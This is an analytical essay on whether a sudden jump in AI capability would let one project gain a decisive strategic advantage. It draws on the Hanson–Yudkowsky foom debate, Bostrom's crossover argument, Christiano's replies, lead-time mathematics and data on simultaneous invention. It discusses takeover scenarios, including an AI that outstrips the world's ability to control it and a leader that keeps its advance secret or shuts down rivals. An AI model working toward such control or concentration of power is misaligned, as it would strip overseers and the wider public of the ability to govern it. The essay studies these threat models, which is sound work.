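# Does a Sudden Jump in AI Capability Put One Project Ahead?

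## What the claim says and how a lead is measured

"Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held a long online debate about that period. The book that collects the debate describes its subject as whether AI systems will be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". One question about takeoff is whether capability will keep to its earlier trend or jump well above it. Another is whether one project will leave the others behind or many will stay roughly level. A project here is a group that develops AI under one control, whether a company, a state programme or a merged effort.

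People often assume that a jump would put one project ahead, so they answer both questions at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a common version of this view, which is that in a fast takeoff, whoever has the first AI of this kind will have complete control over the process. According to the essay, people who expect a slower takeoff should work less on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on being able to steer governments and companies.

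### The claim and its converse

The claim is that if AI capability jumps, one project pulls ahead. A person can accept this and still think a jump unlikely. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, holds a similar view. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the range of human abilities) finds none of the usual arguments for a large jump convincing, but lists one party gaining a decisive advantage among the things to which a jump "lends itself".

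The claim is usually paired with a second one, that no project pulls ahead if progress is smooth. This is equivalent to the converse of the first claim, that if one project pulls ahead, capability has jumped. AI Impacts uses the converse when it writes that a decisive advantage "arguably" requires some large discontinuity. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrases the smooth-progress claim in order to dispute it. On the view he describes, growth will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with trade and theft spreading technology among many factions, so rivals will always be only slightly less powerful than the front-runner and will form coalitions to balance it.

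The AI researcher Paul Christiano held both halves in 2014. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

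The claim and its converse can fail independently. The claim fails if capability jumps but no project pulls ahead, and the converse fails if one project pulls ahead while progress is smooth. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest liners, a clear jump in speed. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that many competitors had prepared to fly for the same newspaper prize, which suggests that the winners were not far ahead. Rifles may be an example of a lead without a jump. Grace reports no jump in the firing rate of guns when breech-loading rifles arrived, and accuracy seems to have improved a little each decade. Yet the western European states that could manufacture rifles had a large military advantage over peoples who could not.

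The converse also has a weaker version, which a few counterexamples would not refute. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, say only that a slow takeoff seems *more likely* to leave many powers in contention. Commercial developers would probably license out copies of their systems, and competitors might have time to develop comparable alternatives.

### When "hard takeoff" already means one project

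Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence: decades or centuries in a slow takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and minutes, hours or days in a fast one. This classification doesn't specify the number of projects, so it remains an open question whether a fast takeoff would favour one of them.

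Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", or foom, is usually a narrower idea, in which a single intelligence quickly outstrips the rest of the world's ability to control it, rather than a whole population of AI systems rising together. Hanson disagreed less about speed than about whether it would be confined to one project. He argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, but he doubted that growth would be extremely uneven between projects.

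Usage has stayed mixed. The abstract of *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) describes "fast takeoff" as a breakthrough within a small group and contrasts it with a continuous, distributed acceleration. His formal test, however, is whether world output will complete a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year, with no reference to groups.

If "hard takeoff" means that one AI outstrips the world, then "a hard takeoff puts one project ahead" is true by definition, so no observation could count for or against it. It is a mistake to present evidence that capability will rise steeply, call that rise a hard takeoff, and then use the other meaning of the term to conclude that one project will lead. The evidence is only about steepness, and the conclusion about a single project comes from the definition. Testing the claim requires a definition of a jump that does not specify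 how many projects end up ahead.

### How large is a jump?

AI Impacts defines a jump, or discontinuity, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what its past trend would predict. The jump's size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived at once. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, until a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

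The size of a jump, measured in years, depends on how one extends the old trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace puts the jump at around 400 years if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, but at 11 or 13 years if they had been following a hyperbolic curve, which fits the record of British warships better.

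Progress can also be very fast without a jump. Between 2014 and late 2018, one family of image generators went from crude black-and-white faces to nearly photorealistic ones through a series of small improvements and more computing power. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes such fast, continuous growth from a discontinuity, and adds that a discontinuity can occur in the rate of growth as well as in the level. The two seem to go together. Grace found a sharp change of growth rate in 15 of 38 historical trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the old trend is a poor guide to progress after a jump.

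A jump on one measure need not be a jump in usefulness or power. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War threw shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was around one mile, but it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of about 2,000 years of progress in the speed of a short message, but Grace estimates that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight. AI Impacts found no clear gain in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though it calls the evidence weak.

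These cases reflect a broader tendency. The trends that Grace classes as product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all the other trends. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the figures are a poor guide to how common jumps are in general, but the difference between the types is still informative. A score on a single AI benchmark looks more like a feature than like the overall value of a system, so a jump in that score is weak evidence that the system's owner has gained much.

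Steady progress can also lead to a sudden jump in value. Boats, for example, may improve steadily until one day they can reach the next island. AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds often produce jumps in value, because developers who foresee a large payoff will spend up to nearly that amount to get it. A gun that is a hundred times more useful may then cost nearly a hundred times more to make. AI Impacts concedes that this argument is theoretical, and it applies only if people see the threshold coming.

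### Two measures of a lead

If a follower will need three months to reach the leader's current level, the leader has a clock-time lead of three months. The capability gap instead measures how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same moment. If both projects follow the same curve, with capability doubling every *D* months, and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's.

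If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's systems 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 2^3, or 8, times as capable. The follower takes three months to reach the leader's current level in both cases, so someone who tracked only release dates would see no difference. A follower a full year behind in the slower field has a longer lag than either but a smaller capability gap than the follower in the faster field, a factor of 2 instead of 8.

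These factors make sense only for quantities that can meaningfully double, such as the amount of research a system completes in a day. They do not make sense for many test scores, because a system that scores 80 percent is not in any useful sense twice as capable as one that scores 40 percent.

The size of a jump is also measured in years, but it is not the length of the lead the jump creates. Suppose two projects are level in a field where capability doubles every year, and one makes a jump worth two years of progress. It is now ahead by a factor of four. If the rival can only continue at the old rate, it will need two years to reach the leader's present level. If it can copy the breakthrough in three months, the clock-time lead is three months, however large the gap was in the meantime. Which of these happens is not part of the definition of a jump.

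### What "pulling ahead" can mean

The phrase "one project pulls ahead" can thus mean that the capability gap has widened or that the clock-time lead has lengthened. Many writers on takeoff mean something much stronger, which Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage. A project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (Bostrom, quoted in Sotala 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). The threshold depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out.

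A project can therefore have an enormous capability gap over its nearest rival and still fall short. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then it would produce only a modest fraction of total output, and after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. One commenter replied that a project need not outproduce everyone, since it might be enough to overpower the armies that matter or to steal wealth faster than the world creates it. Christiano answered that theft works only for a project that is better at it than the rest of the world, and that others would be more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets by force. The exchange doesn't settle how large the gap must be, but it does show that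 the answer depends on what the project is better at, such as production, warfare or theft.

The early atomic bomb raises the same difficulty. It was a very large jump in one measure, and only the United States had it. One reader commented on Grace's post that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities at once with its few bombs. Another thought this unlikely, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace found the first scenario plausible but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found the same route hard.

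Who controls the systems matters as much as what they can do. Grace imagines an AI program whose running copies can together do far more than the rest of humanity combined. If the developer has sold versions of it to many organisations, and each has adapted its copies to its own goals, no single party controls them all. The AI has in a sense taken over the world, but on behalf of much of society. Grace thinks control of new technologies usually spreads in this way.

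How far it holds for AI depends on the terms of sale. A buyer who runs its own copy is in a stronger position than one who rents access that the developer can withdraw. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes how an actor that controls AI services that governments and industries depend on could dictate terms and resist governance. It treats this economic route separately from a decisive advantage in military and intelligence capabilities. A developer with many customers might therefore have considerable power over them and still be far from the world domination in Bostrom's definition.

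## Why a sharp jump could put one project ahead

The best-known argument for the claim is in chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It compares how long a takeoff lasts with how far ahead the leading project is when its takeoff starts. If the takeoff is shorter than the lead, the leader will finish its takeoff before the second project starts its own.

### How far apart rivals have been

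To estimate a typical lead, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The second country was about 49 months behind the first with the fission bomb, 36 months with the hydrogen bomb, 4 months with satellites, 1 month with human spaceflight, 4 months with intercontinental missiles, and 60 months with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. As Katja Grace summarises the chapter, leading projects have been a few months to a few years ahead.

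All six gaps are longer than a takeoff of a few days. They already include the effects of copying, since the follower often benefited from espionage and published information, and seeing that something works encourages others to try it. A second project could join a week-long takeoff only if it were closer behind than either superpower was in any of these races.

Six cases are a small sample, and all of them needed factories, reactors or rockets. Ideas that need only a computer could spread faster, though they can also stay secret for years. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom accepts that lags have shrunk over history (China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years) but doubts they will disappear. Some projects will have better staff or happen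 on better ideas, and a rival may need many months to switch to a superior approach even if it can watch the leader closely.

### One lead, three takeoffs

Suppose the leader enters takeoff six months before its rival, and takeoff multiplies the research its systems can do in a day by 1,024, or ten doublings. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the doublings are evenly spaced and that capability levels off afterwards.

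| Length of takeoff | Follower's position when the leader finishes | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Still about 25 weeks from starting | At least 1,024 times |
| One year | Six months in | 32 times |
| Ten years | Nine and a half years in | 1.4 times |

If capability had been doubling once a year before takeoff, the ten-year takeoff continues the old trend, while the one-week takeoff fits about ten years of progress into a week. The leader's six-month lead hardly matters in the slow takeoff, but in the fast one it gives the leader a thousandfold advantage for almost half a year.

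The one-year takeoff is less clear, because both projects are in takeoff at once. Bostrom argues that the follower may still be far inferior when the leader finishes, because he expects takeoff to accelerate. It speeds up at what he calls the crossover, when the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world do together. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. With a six-month lead, the leader finishes in month 12, and the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. If two of the ten doublings come before the crossover and eight after it, the leader finishes about 400 times as capable as the follower, compared with 32 times if the doublings were evenly spaced. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a hill, who move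 farther apart once the first starts down the other side.

Other writers have since assumed a similar pattern. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff scenario in which a capability index takes about 15 months to reach its halfway point and about three more to cover the rest. These numbers are not estimates, so they illustrate Bostrom's point without adding evidence for it.

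Grace noticed that before the crossover, by definition, most of the improvement comes from outside the system, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The leader might then reach the crossover with only a small advantage, and almost all of the gap would have to open during the steep growth that follows.

### Why a steep path leaves the clock-time lead unchanged

The three takeoffs are examples of a general result. Let *N* be a project's capability, and suppose that its rate of progress depends only on the capability it already has:

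d*N*/d*t* = *f*(*N*)

Suppose that the same function *f* holds for both projects, and that the follower passes some starting level *L* months after the leader. If we shift the leader's curve *L* months later, its value at time *t* is *N*(*t* − *L*) and it rises at the rate *f*(*N*(*t* − *L*)), so it obeys the same equation. It also passes the starting level when the follower does, so it is the follower's curve. The follower will therefore always need *L* months to reach the leader's present level. This is true however steep the path is, because the follower climbs the steep stretch at the same speed, *L* months later.

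The capability gap can change even if the follower stays *L* months behind on the same path. The ratio between the two projects' capabilities is *N*(*t*) / *N*(*t* − *L*), the factor by which the leader has grown in the last *L* months. If growth accelerates, the ratio rises. If a sudden step multiplies capability by 100, the ratio becomes about 100 times larger for *L* months, then falls back when the follower takes the same step. If the leader's capability levels off, the follower reaches the same level *L* months later and the gap closes.

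Bostrom's growth model shows how quickly the ratio between a leader's capability and a follower's can change. He supposes that outside effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months until the crossover, and that the system then adds effort of its own in proportion to its capacity. The next doubling takes only seven and a half months. In the model, capacity becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover, though physical limits would stop it before then. If a follower is on the same path six months behind, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower when the leader reaches the crossover. It is 2.3 times as capable 12 months after the crossover, about 8 times at 17 months, and about 69 times at 17.9 months. The ratio grows this much even though the follower never slows down and stays six months behind.

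Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to national economies. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. If growth gets faster as an economy gets bigger, the larger country pulls further ahead. But once the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, the others catch up, unless it has used its lead to gain a permanent advantage, such as control of most of the solar system's resources.

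If two projects follow the same path, the capability gap between them grows while progress accelerates, but the follower stays the same amount of time behind, and the gap closes if progress levels off. Some versions of the argument therefore claim too much. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one of them, the "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI passes a certain threshold the gap between the leading actor and the others could only grow, so that even a small lead would become insurmountable. A leader with a six-month lead has about six months to turn a temporary gap into a lasting advantage. If it needs longer, the follower will reach the capability that created the gap before the leader has secured its advantage.

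The result also depends on the assumption that only a project's own capability drives its progress. In Gan's model, progress also depends on computing power, which doubles every six months whatever the projects do. A project that starts later has more computing power at each stage than the leader had at that stage, so it moves faster. Gan's growth equation implies that a follower that started six months late, but had as much computing power as the leader on any given date, would finish only about 2.4 months behind. This calculation would not hold if the leader could buy up most of the chips.

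Copying breaks the assumption in another way. Gan also describes a follower that does weaker research of its own and learns from the leader. It is six months behind, but Gan assumes it would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because there would be less left to copy as it got closer. These figures are consistent only if about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. When a follower relies this heavily on copying, the number of months it is behind is a poor guide to how long it will need to catch up.

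### Christiano's reply

Christiano notes in a guest contribution to Grace's post that new technologies have usually spread throughout the world, or in wartime within one country or coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. The group will also usually want to sell or lease its technology, which is more useful the more widely people can use it. War makes this riskier, because sales may strengthen an enemy, but even then Christiano expects coalitions to form and share technology until at most a handful of factions remain. Anyone who thinks that AI will give one project a decisive advantage therefore has to explain why AI is unusual.

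The main explanation Christiano found in Bostrom for how one project could get ahead was an abrupt rise in productivity. He estimated that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain, which would let it do the work of a ten-trillion-dollar team. That gain is a little more than 13 doublings, so if productivity normally doubled every year, the team would need a jump of about 13 years of progress in its output as a whole, not just on one benchmark. If it were instead six months ahead on a shared path, productivity would have to double about every two weeks throughout those six months. Christiano thought a jump that large was conceivable but unlikely.

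The figure depends heavily on the size of the team. By the same calculation, a project with a budget of a hundred billion dollars would need only a 100-fold gain, or fewer than seven doublings. The estimate is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that a small group of inventors could get ahead than to the idea that a large company or a state programme could.

Christiano still accepted that a very fast and surprising change would favour one party, and he described how this could happen without theft or conquest. AI research capacity might go from a small part of the world's valuable resources to most of them. This wouldn't much matter if it happened slowly, but if it happened abruptly, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could find itself with 90 percent. He considered this unlikely, and thought that clearer communication beforehand could make it much less likely.

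So Christiano and Bostrom disagree mostly about whether a jump will happen, and much less about what would follow. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, separates the two issues with a thought experiment in which an AI capable of improving itself suddenly appears in today's world, where nobody else has anything close to it. According to the page, even Christiano would probably then expect a single winner. In the future he actually predicts, the runners-up already have systems almost as good, so they can resist the leader and soon reach its current level. Grace similarly observes that few people believe one AI project will get to dictate the future, but often because they doubt that a project could become more capable than the rest of the world in less than a month.

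### Can one insight be worth that much?

A single very good idea might give a project such a jump. Yudkowsky thought that one insight could produce an enormous gain, while Hanson thought this was very rare. According to Grace, Hanson saw their debate as largely about whether any "architectural" innovations remain, and he seems to have meant innovations with a very large effect.

Hanson had worked in AI research for nine years, until about two decades before Grace's post, and had never seen the choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He thought that getting many details right mattered much more in most big systems, and that researchers had explored possible architectures for a long time and mostly rediscovered variations on earlier findings.

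This is first-hand evidence, but it comes from one person and from a period that ended in the 1990s. It suggests that big architectural gains are uncommon, but Yudkowsky's view requires only one exception. Nuclear fission shows that a new principle can produce a huge jump on some measure. It doesn't show that AI has an undiscovered principle of this kind, or that the gain would extend to everything a project needs to dominate.

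The answer also affects who could make the jump. Bostrom thought that if a self-improving AI depended on getting only a few basic principles right, a small team or even an individual might build one. A system with many parts that all need careful tuning would probably require a large project. Yudkowsky's picture therefore makes it easier for one group to jump alone, but it also makes the lead easier to steal than one made up of thousands of small details, because a rival who learns a single insight has learned most of what it needs.

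Bostrom's argument doesn't require a single great insight. After the crossover, progress could become steep because AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Grace asked her readers why intelligence should explode when invested money grows steadily. One replied that an AI improving its own design would be an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth looks steady to the people living through it but would look explosive to a premodern society. The comparison makes rapid growth easier to imagine, but it gives little support to the case for a single winner, because modern growth did not stay within one firm or country.

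### Four premises

Bostrom's argument from a sudden jump to one dominant project depends on four premises. Evidence that capability will rise steeply does not by itself establish any of them.

A sharp jump puts one project ahead only if that project makes the jump alone. Bostrom infers that it would from the gaps between past projects, but those gaps are a good guide only if the same event doesn't set off several takeoffs at once. If many developers are waiting for the same missing ingredient, they may jump within weeks of each other.

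Rivals must also be unable to copy the advance before the leader has secured its lead. A one-week takeoff does not help much if the leader then needs a year to make its position safe and a rival can copy the system in three months. Secrecy would help the leader. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that outsiders would see little of a rapid rise in capability inside a laboratory until the developer decided to deploy its systems. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to fall sharply once AI systems, instead of people, hold the leader's secrets.

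For a jump to put one project ahead, the gain has to be large enough relative to what rivals have when the leader tries to use it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over competitors with today's systems, but not over competitors whose AI is only slightly behind. The gap must also last, as *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues against Bostrom, adding that a small lead is usually not enough for decisive power.

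An example from Forethought shows how demanding these conditions can be. Suppose a company has a monopoly on the best AI for another nine months and has used it to acquire a trillion dollars' worth of machines and factories. The rest of the world has about 400 trillion dollars' worth of physical capital. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching 512 trillion dollars. Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after human-level AI arrives, so it thought the company would probably fall short. According to a later note, the company's success is more plausible if AI has by then advanced well beyond human level.

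Finally, the leader has to keep the advance instead of selling it. Grace doubts that developers will find it hard to choose between the two, since one option will probably be obviously better in the circumstances. She gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who could reasonably have seen it as a way to speed up their own improvement enormously, but would probably have been wrong to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power.

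## Why several projects may make the same jump together

Whether a project jumps alone depends largely on what causes the jump. If the cause is a new generation of chips, every project that can buy them will get them at about the same time. If the cause is an idea that one research team has kept secret, other projects gain nothing until the idea leaks or someone else thinks of it.

### Shared and private causes

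Mark Lemley, a professor of patent law, gives several reasons why inventors often make the same invention at about the same time, and most of them apply to AI. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), he imagines that batteries suddenly become much cheaper and longer-lasting. Many inventors would then build portable versions of devices that used to need a power outlet. A new chip could have the same effect on a training method that is well known but too expensive to use. Inventors also build on one another's work. If someone publishes the twelfth step of a long process, many people can start on the thirteenth at the same time.

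An ability may also appear only when training reaches a certain scale. Suppose this threshold is the same for every project, and each project's computing power doubles every six months. A project with 90 percent of the leader's computing power will reach the threshold about a month after the leader, and one with half the leader's computing power will reach it six months after. Outsiders would see separate breakthroughs, though no project had discovered anything the others lacked. But if one project has ten times the computing power of its nearest rival, it will reach the threshold about 20 months earlier and jump alone.

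AI Impacts reviews an argument that AI capability could jump because intelligence depends on a single, fairly simple algorithm. If nobody has found the algorithm yet, whoever finds it might jump alone. If researchers already have it in today's neural networks and lack only the hardware to run it at sufficient scale, every project that can afford the hardware may jump at about the same time. AI Impacts considers the first version of the argument weak, because large jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things.

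Projects also hire people with similar training, who may respond to the same problem in the same way. *The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) studied engineers who developed standards for mobile phone networks, most of whom had degrees in closely related subjects. Public records showed who attended the 77 meetings in the data, which together had 939 participants from 53 firms. Two patents were more likely to be similar if both firms had received the same information at a meeting, and more likely still if the inventors had met in person. Meeting in person made similarity up to about five times as likely, but the likelihood was still 2.3 percent at most. The study took similar training for granted, so it didn't measure the effect of training. Some of the engineers may also have picked up ideas from each other, which would be diffusion rather than independent invention.

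AI systems that do research could also lead several projects to the same jump, because they learn from much the same literature. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an idea from The AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes up the results. Months later, human researchers published a more in-depth version of effectively the same idea. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, speculated that the system and the researchers had both reached it from the same body of knowledge. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that projects with similar automated researchers might make similar discoveries.

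Some causes of a jump are private to one project, such as secret methods and luck. Lemley notes that when only one person makes an invention, the reason is often an accident or an error in an experiment. Rivals are unlikely to have the same accident at about the same time.

Secrecy could also make projects less alike over time. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews a study of science during the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Each year, the two sides' papers became less similar in topic. Soviet and American mathematicians were isolated from each other for longer. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on a kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Machine learning has been far more open. Huang (2026) notes in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial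 Intelligence Research* that preprints spread ideas within months. If the leading projects stop publishing, they will still buy similar chips and hire similar graduates, but their methods may diverge.

### How common is simultaneous discovery?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* concluded, according to AcaWiki's summary, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

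Robert Merton, another sociologist, made a stronger claim in 1961. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so the discoveries that need a special explanation are those that only one person makes. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, the scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unknown at his death. Other people later made them again. Merton's collection contained 264 cases, according to Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*

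Two years later, Merton (1963) qualified this argument in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If only a few people work on a problem, a solution within any given period may be far from inevitable.

Lemley combined earlier surveys with the histories of famous inventions, including the steam engine, the steamboat and the telephone, and concluded that almost all significant inventions were made by two or more independent teams at nearly the same time. He also cites evidence that 90 to 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. This shows that independent invention is common among disputed patents, but not how far apart in time the inventions were.

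These counts depend on what qualifies as the same invention. Ogburn and Thomas named five people who claimed to have invented the steamboat. Lemley himself notes that Robert Fulton patented his version decades after some of the others, so one entry on such a list can cover several different boats over a long period. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects that Lemley treats simultaneous inventors as having the same invention when they often didn't. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, in *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), dispute his accounts of Edison, the Wright brothers and Watt, among others. Lemley rejected their criticism in *Lemley Responds* (2011).

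The results of a later count depend on how multiple invention is defined. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, or 55 percent, he found more than one plausibly independent effort, including serious attempts that failed and written descriptions of a mechanism that could have worked. When he required several successes or near-successes, the number fell to 72, or 38 percent. Even the stricter figure is high, but Potter did not require the efforts to be close together in time. His broader count includes the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld, who probably never built one, had patented a similar idea in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs went to file its own patent.

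Automated searches have a similar problem. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) uses citation patterns to find papers that may report the same discovery. The researchers checked 80 highly cited candidates by hand and found that 64 were simultaneous discoveries in some sense, but only 34 of these were independent. In the other 30, the same authors had spread their findings over several papers.

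Requiring an exact match would be too strict for AI, because a rival that reaches the same capability by a different method threatens the leader just as much. But near-misses count for less than they do in Potter's broader total, because a system that almost works may not enable its owner to resist one that does.

Clancy's more basic objection is that a list of cases shows only that simultaneous discovery is possible. Measuring how often it happens also requires counting the discoveries that only one person made. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on. Clancy estimates from this that about 2.5 percent of projects were beaten at some point before they finished. A study of protein structures found multiple independent discovery in 2.9 percent of cases, while disputes over who invented something first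 affected about 0.02 percent of US patents.

These rates are for ordinary research, and important problems attract more people. In the study of proteins, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly likely if people can see in advance that an idea will be important, and much less likely if its importance becomes clear only afterwards. Everyone can see that better AI would be valuable, but the specific idea that leads to a jump may look unpromising until it works.

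### How long until the second project?

A simple model turns rates of discovery into an expected lead. Suppose *n* projects are looking for the same advance, and each finds it independently at a constant rate *r* per year. When the first project succeeds, *n* − 1 projects are still looking, so their combined rate is (*n* − 1)*r*. The expected wait from the first project to the second is therefore

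1 / ((*n* − 1)*r*)

The chance that the second project arrives within *t* years of the first is 1 − e^(−(*n* − 1)*rt*). The table gives the results for five projects. The calculation leaves out copying, which would shorten the waits.

| Rate per project (*r*) | Expected wait from first to second | Second arrives within a week | Within a month | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year | 5 years | 0.4% | 2% | 5% |
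| 0.5 a year | 6 months | 4% | 15% | 39% |
| 6 a year | 15 days | 37% | 86% | More than 99% |

If each project finds the advance independently at a rate of 0.5 a year, it will take two years on average. With five such projects, the gap between the first and the second to find it will average six months, with about a 15 percent chance of being under a month. If the advance is ten times harder to find, so that each project's rate is 0.05 a year, the average gap is five years. Independent effort alone therefore doesn't make near-simultaneous jumps likely. At the original rate, an average gap of one week would require 105 projects.

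Having fewer projects lengthens the expected lead. Merton's point about inevitability applies here too. If five projects merge into two, and each still has a rate of 0.5 a year, the expected wait for a second project to make the jump rises from six months to two years.

Clancy's figures correspond to much longer waits. If everyone else in a field has a combined 2 to 3 percent chance per year of making a discovery, the expected wait for a second discoverer is roughly 40 years. At 10 percent, Clancy's illustrative figure for important papers, the wait is about ten years. Neither figure is an estimate for AI, where a few well-funded projects are all trying to build more capable systems. But the long lists of multiple discoveries don't imply that rivals will match a discovery within months.

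### How shared causes shorten the wait

The model assumes that the projects succeed independently, but shared causes break this assumption. Suppose each of the five projects makes the advance at a rate of 0.05 a year with existing chips and 6 a year with a new chip. The advance may take years, but once all five projects have the new chip, the expected wait between the first jump and the second is 15 days. If one project makes the advance with existing chips, its rivals may still have to wait for the new chip.

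Sometimes little discovery is needed after the shared cause arrives, and the projects differ only in how quickly they can use it. Suppose each of the five can jump as soon as its new chips are running, and the chips start running at random times within a six-month period. The expected gap between the first and second jumps is then one month. This gap depends only on how far apart the projects start using the chips, not on how long the chips took to develop.

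There is some statistical evidence that discoveries are not independent. Merton's model implied that the number of people who make each discovery should follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent chance events produce when they have the same average rate. Li and colleagues compared this prediction with four datasets, including Merton's own cases and a collection of 1,434. In all four, a few discoveries had many more discoverers than the model predicts. Shared causes could produce this pattern, but so could differences in how many people work on each problem. In the largest dataset, papers also counted as making the same discovery if they had displaced the same earlier work, which is a loose criterion.

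An average rate can be misleading. Suppose half of all possible advances have a rate of 0.9 a year per project and the other half have a rate of 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but with five projects the expected wait for a second project to make the same advance is about 17 months instead of six. The chance that a second project does so within a month is still about 15 percent. Many of the leads would be short, but some would last for years, long enough to give one project a large advantage.

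### When near-simultaneous arrival isn't enough

A rival that jumps a few weeks after the leader can stop it from pulling ahead for good only if the leader needs longer than that to secure its lead. The third row of the table, where a shared cause has raised every project's rate, is the most favourable case for the rivals. In that case, if the leader needs three months, a second project will almost certainly jump in time. But if the leader can secure its lead by the end of a one-week takeoff, there is a 63 percent chance that no rival will have started by then. Bostrom's timing argument then still applies, even though the projects jump only about two weeks apart on average.

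If securing a lead takes much longer, rivals may make the jump close together even without a shared cause. With five independent projects, each making the jump at a rate of 0.5 a year, there is an 86 percent chance that a second project will do so within a year of the first. A leader that needs a year to secure its position will probably see a rival make the jump before then. A leader that needed much less time could secure its lead first, even with the same jump and the same rate of discovery.

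Rivals who reach an invention at almost the same time don't always end up in equal positions, as the telephone shows. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed at the patent office on 14 February 1876, only hours apart. Western Union bought the rights to Gray's invention, but the legal dispute that followed ended in Bell's favour in 1879, and patent law gave his side exclusive rights. An AI project that wanted a similar result would need to gain some way to exclude its rivals before they caught up, such as control over chips or the power to shut down their work.

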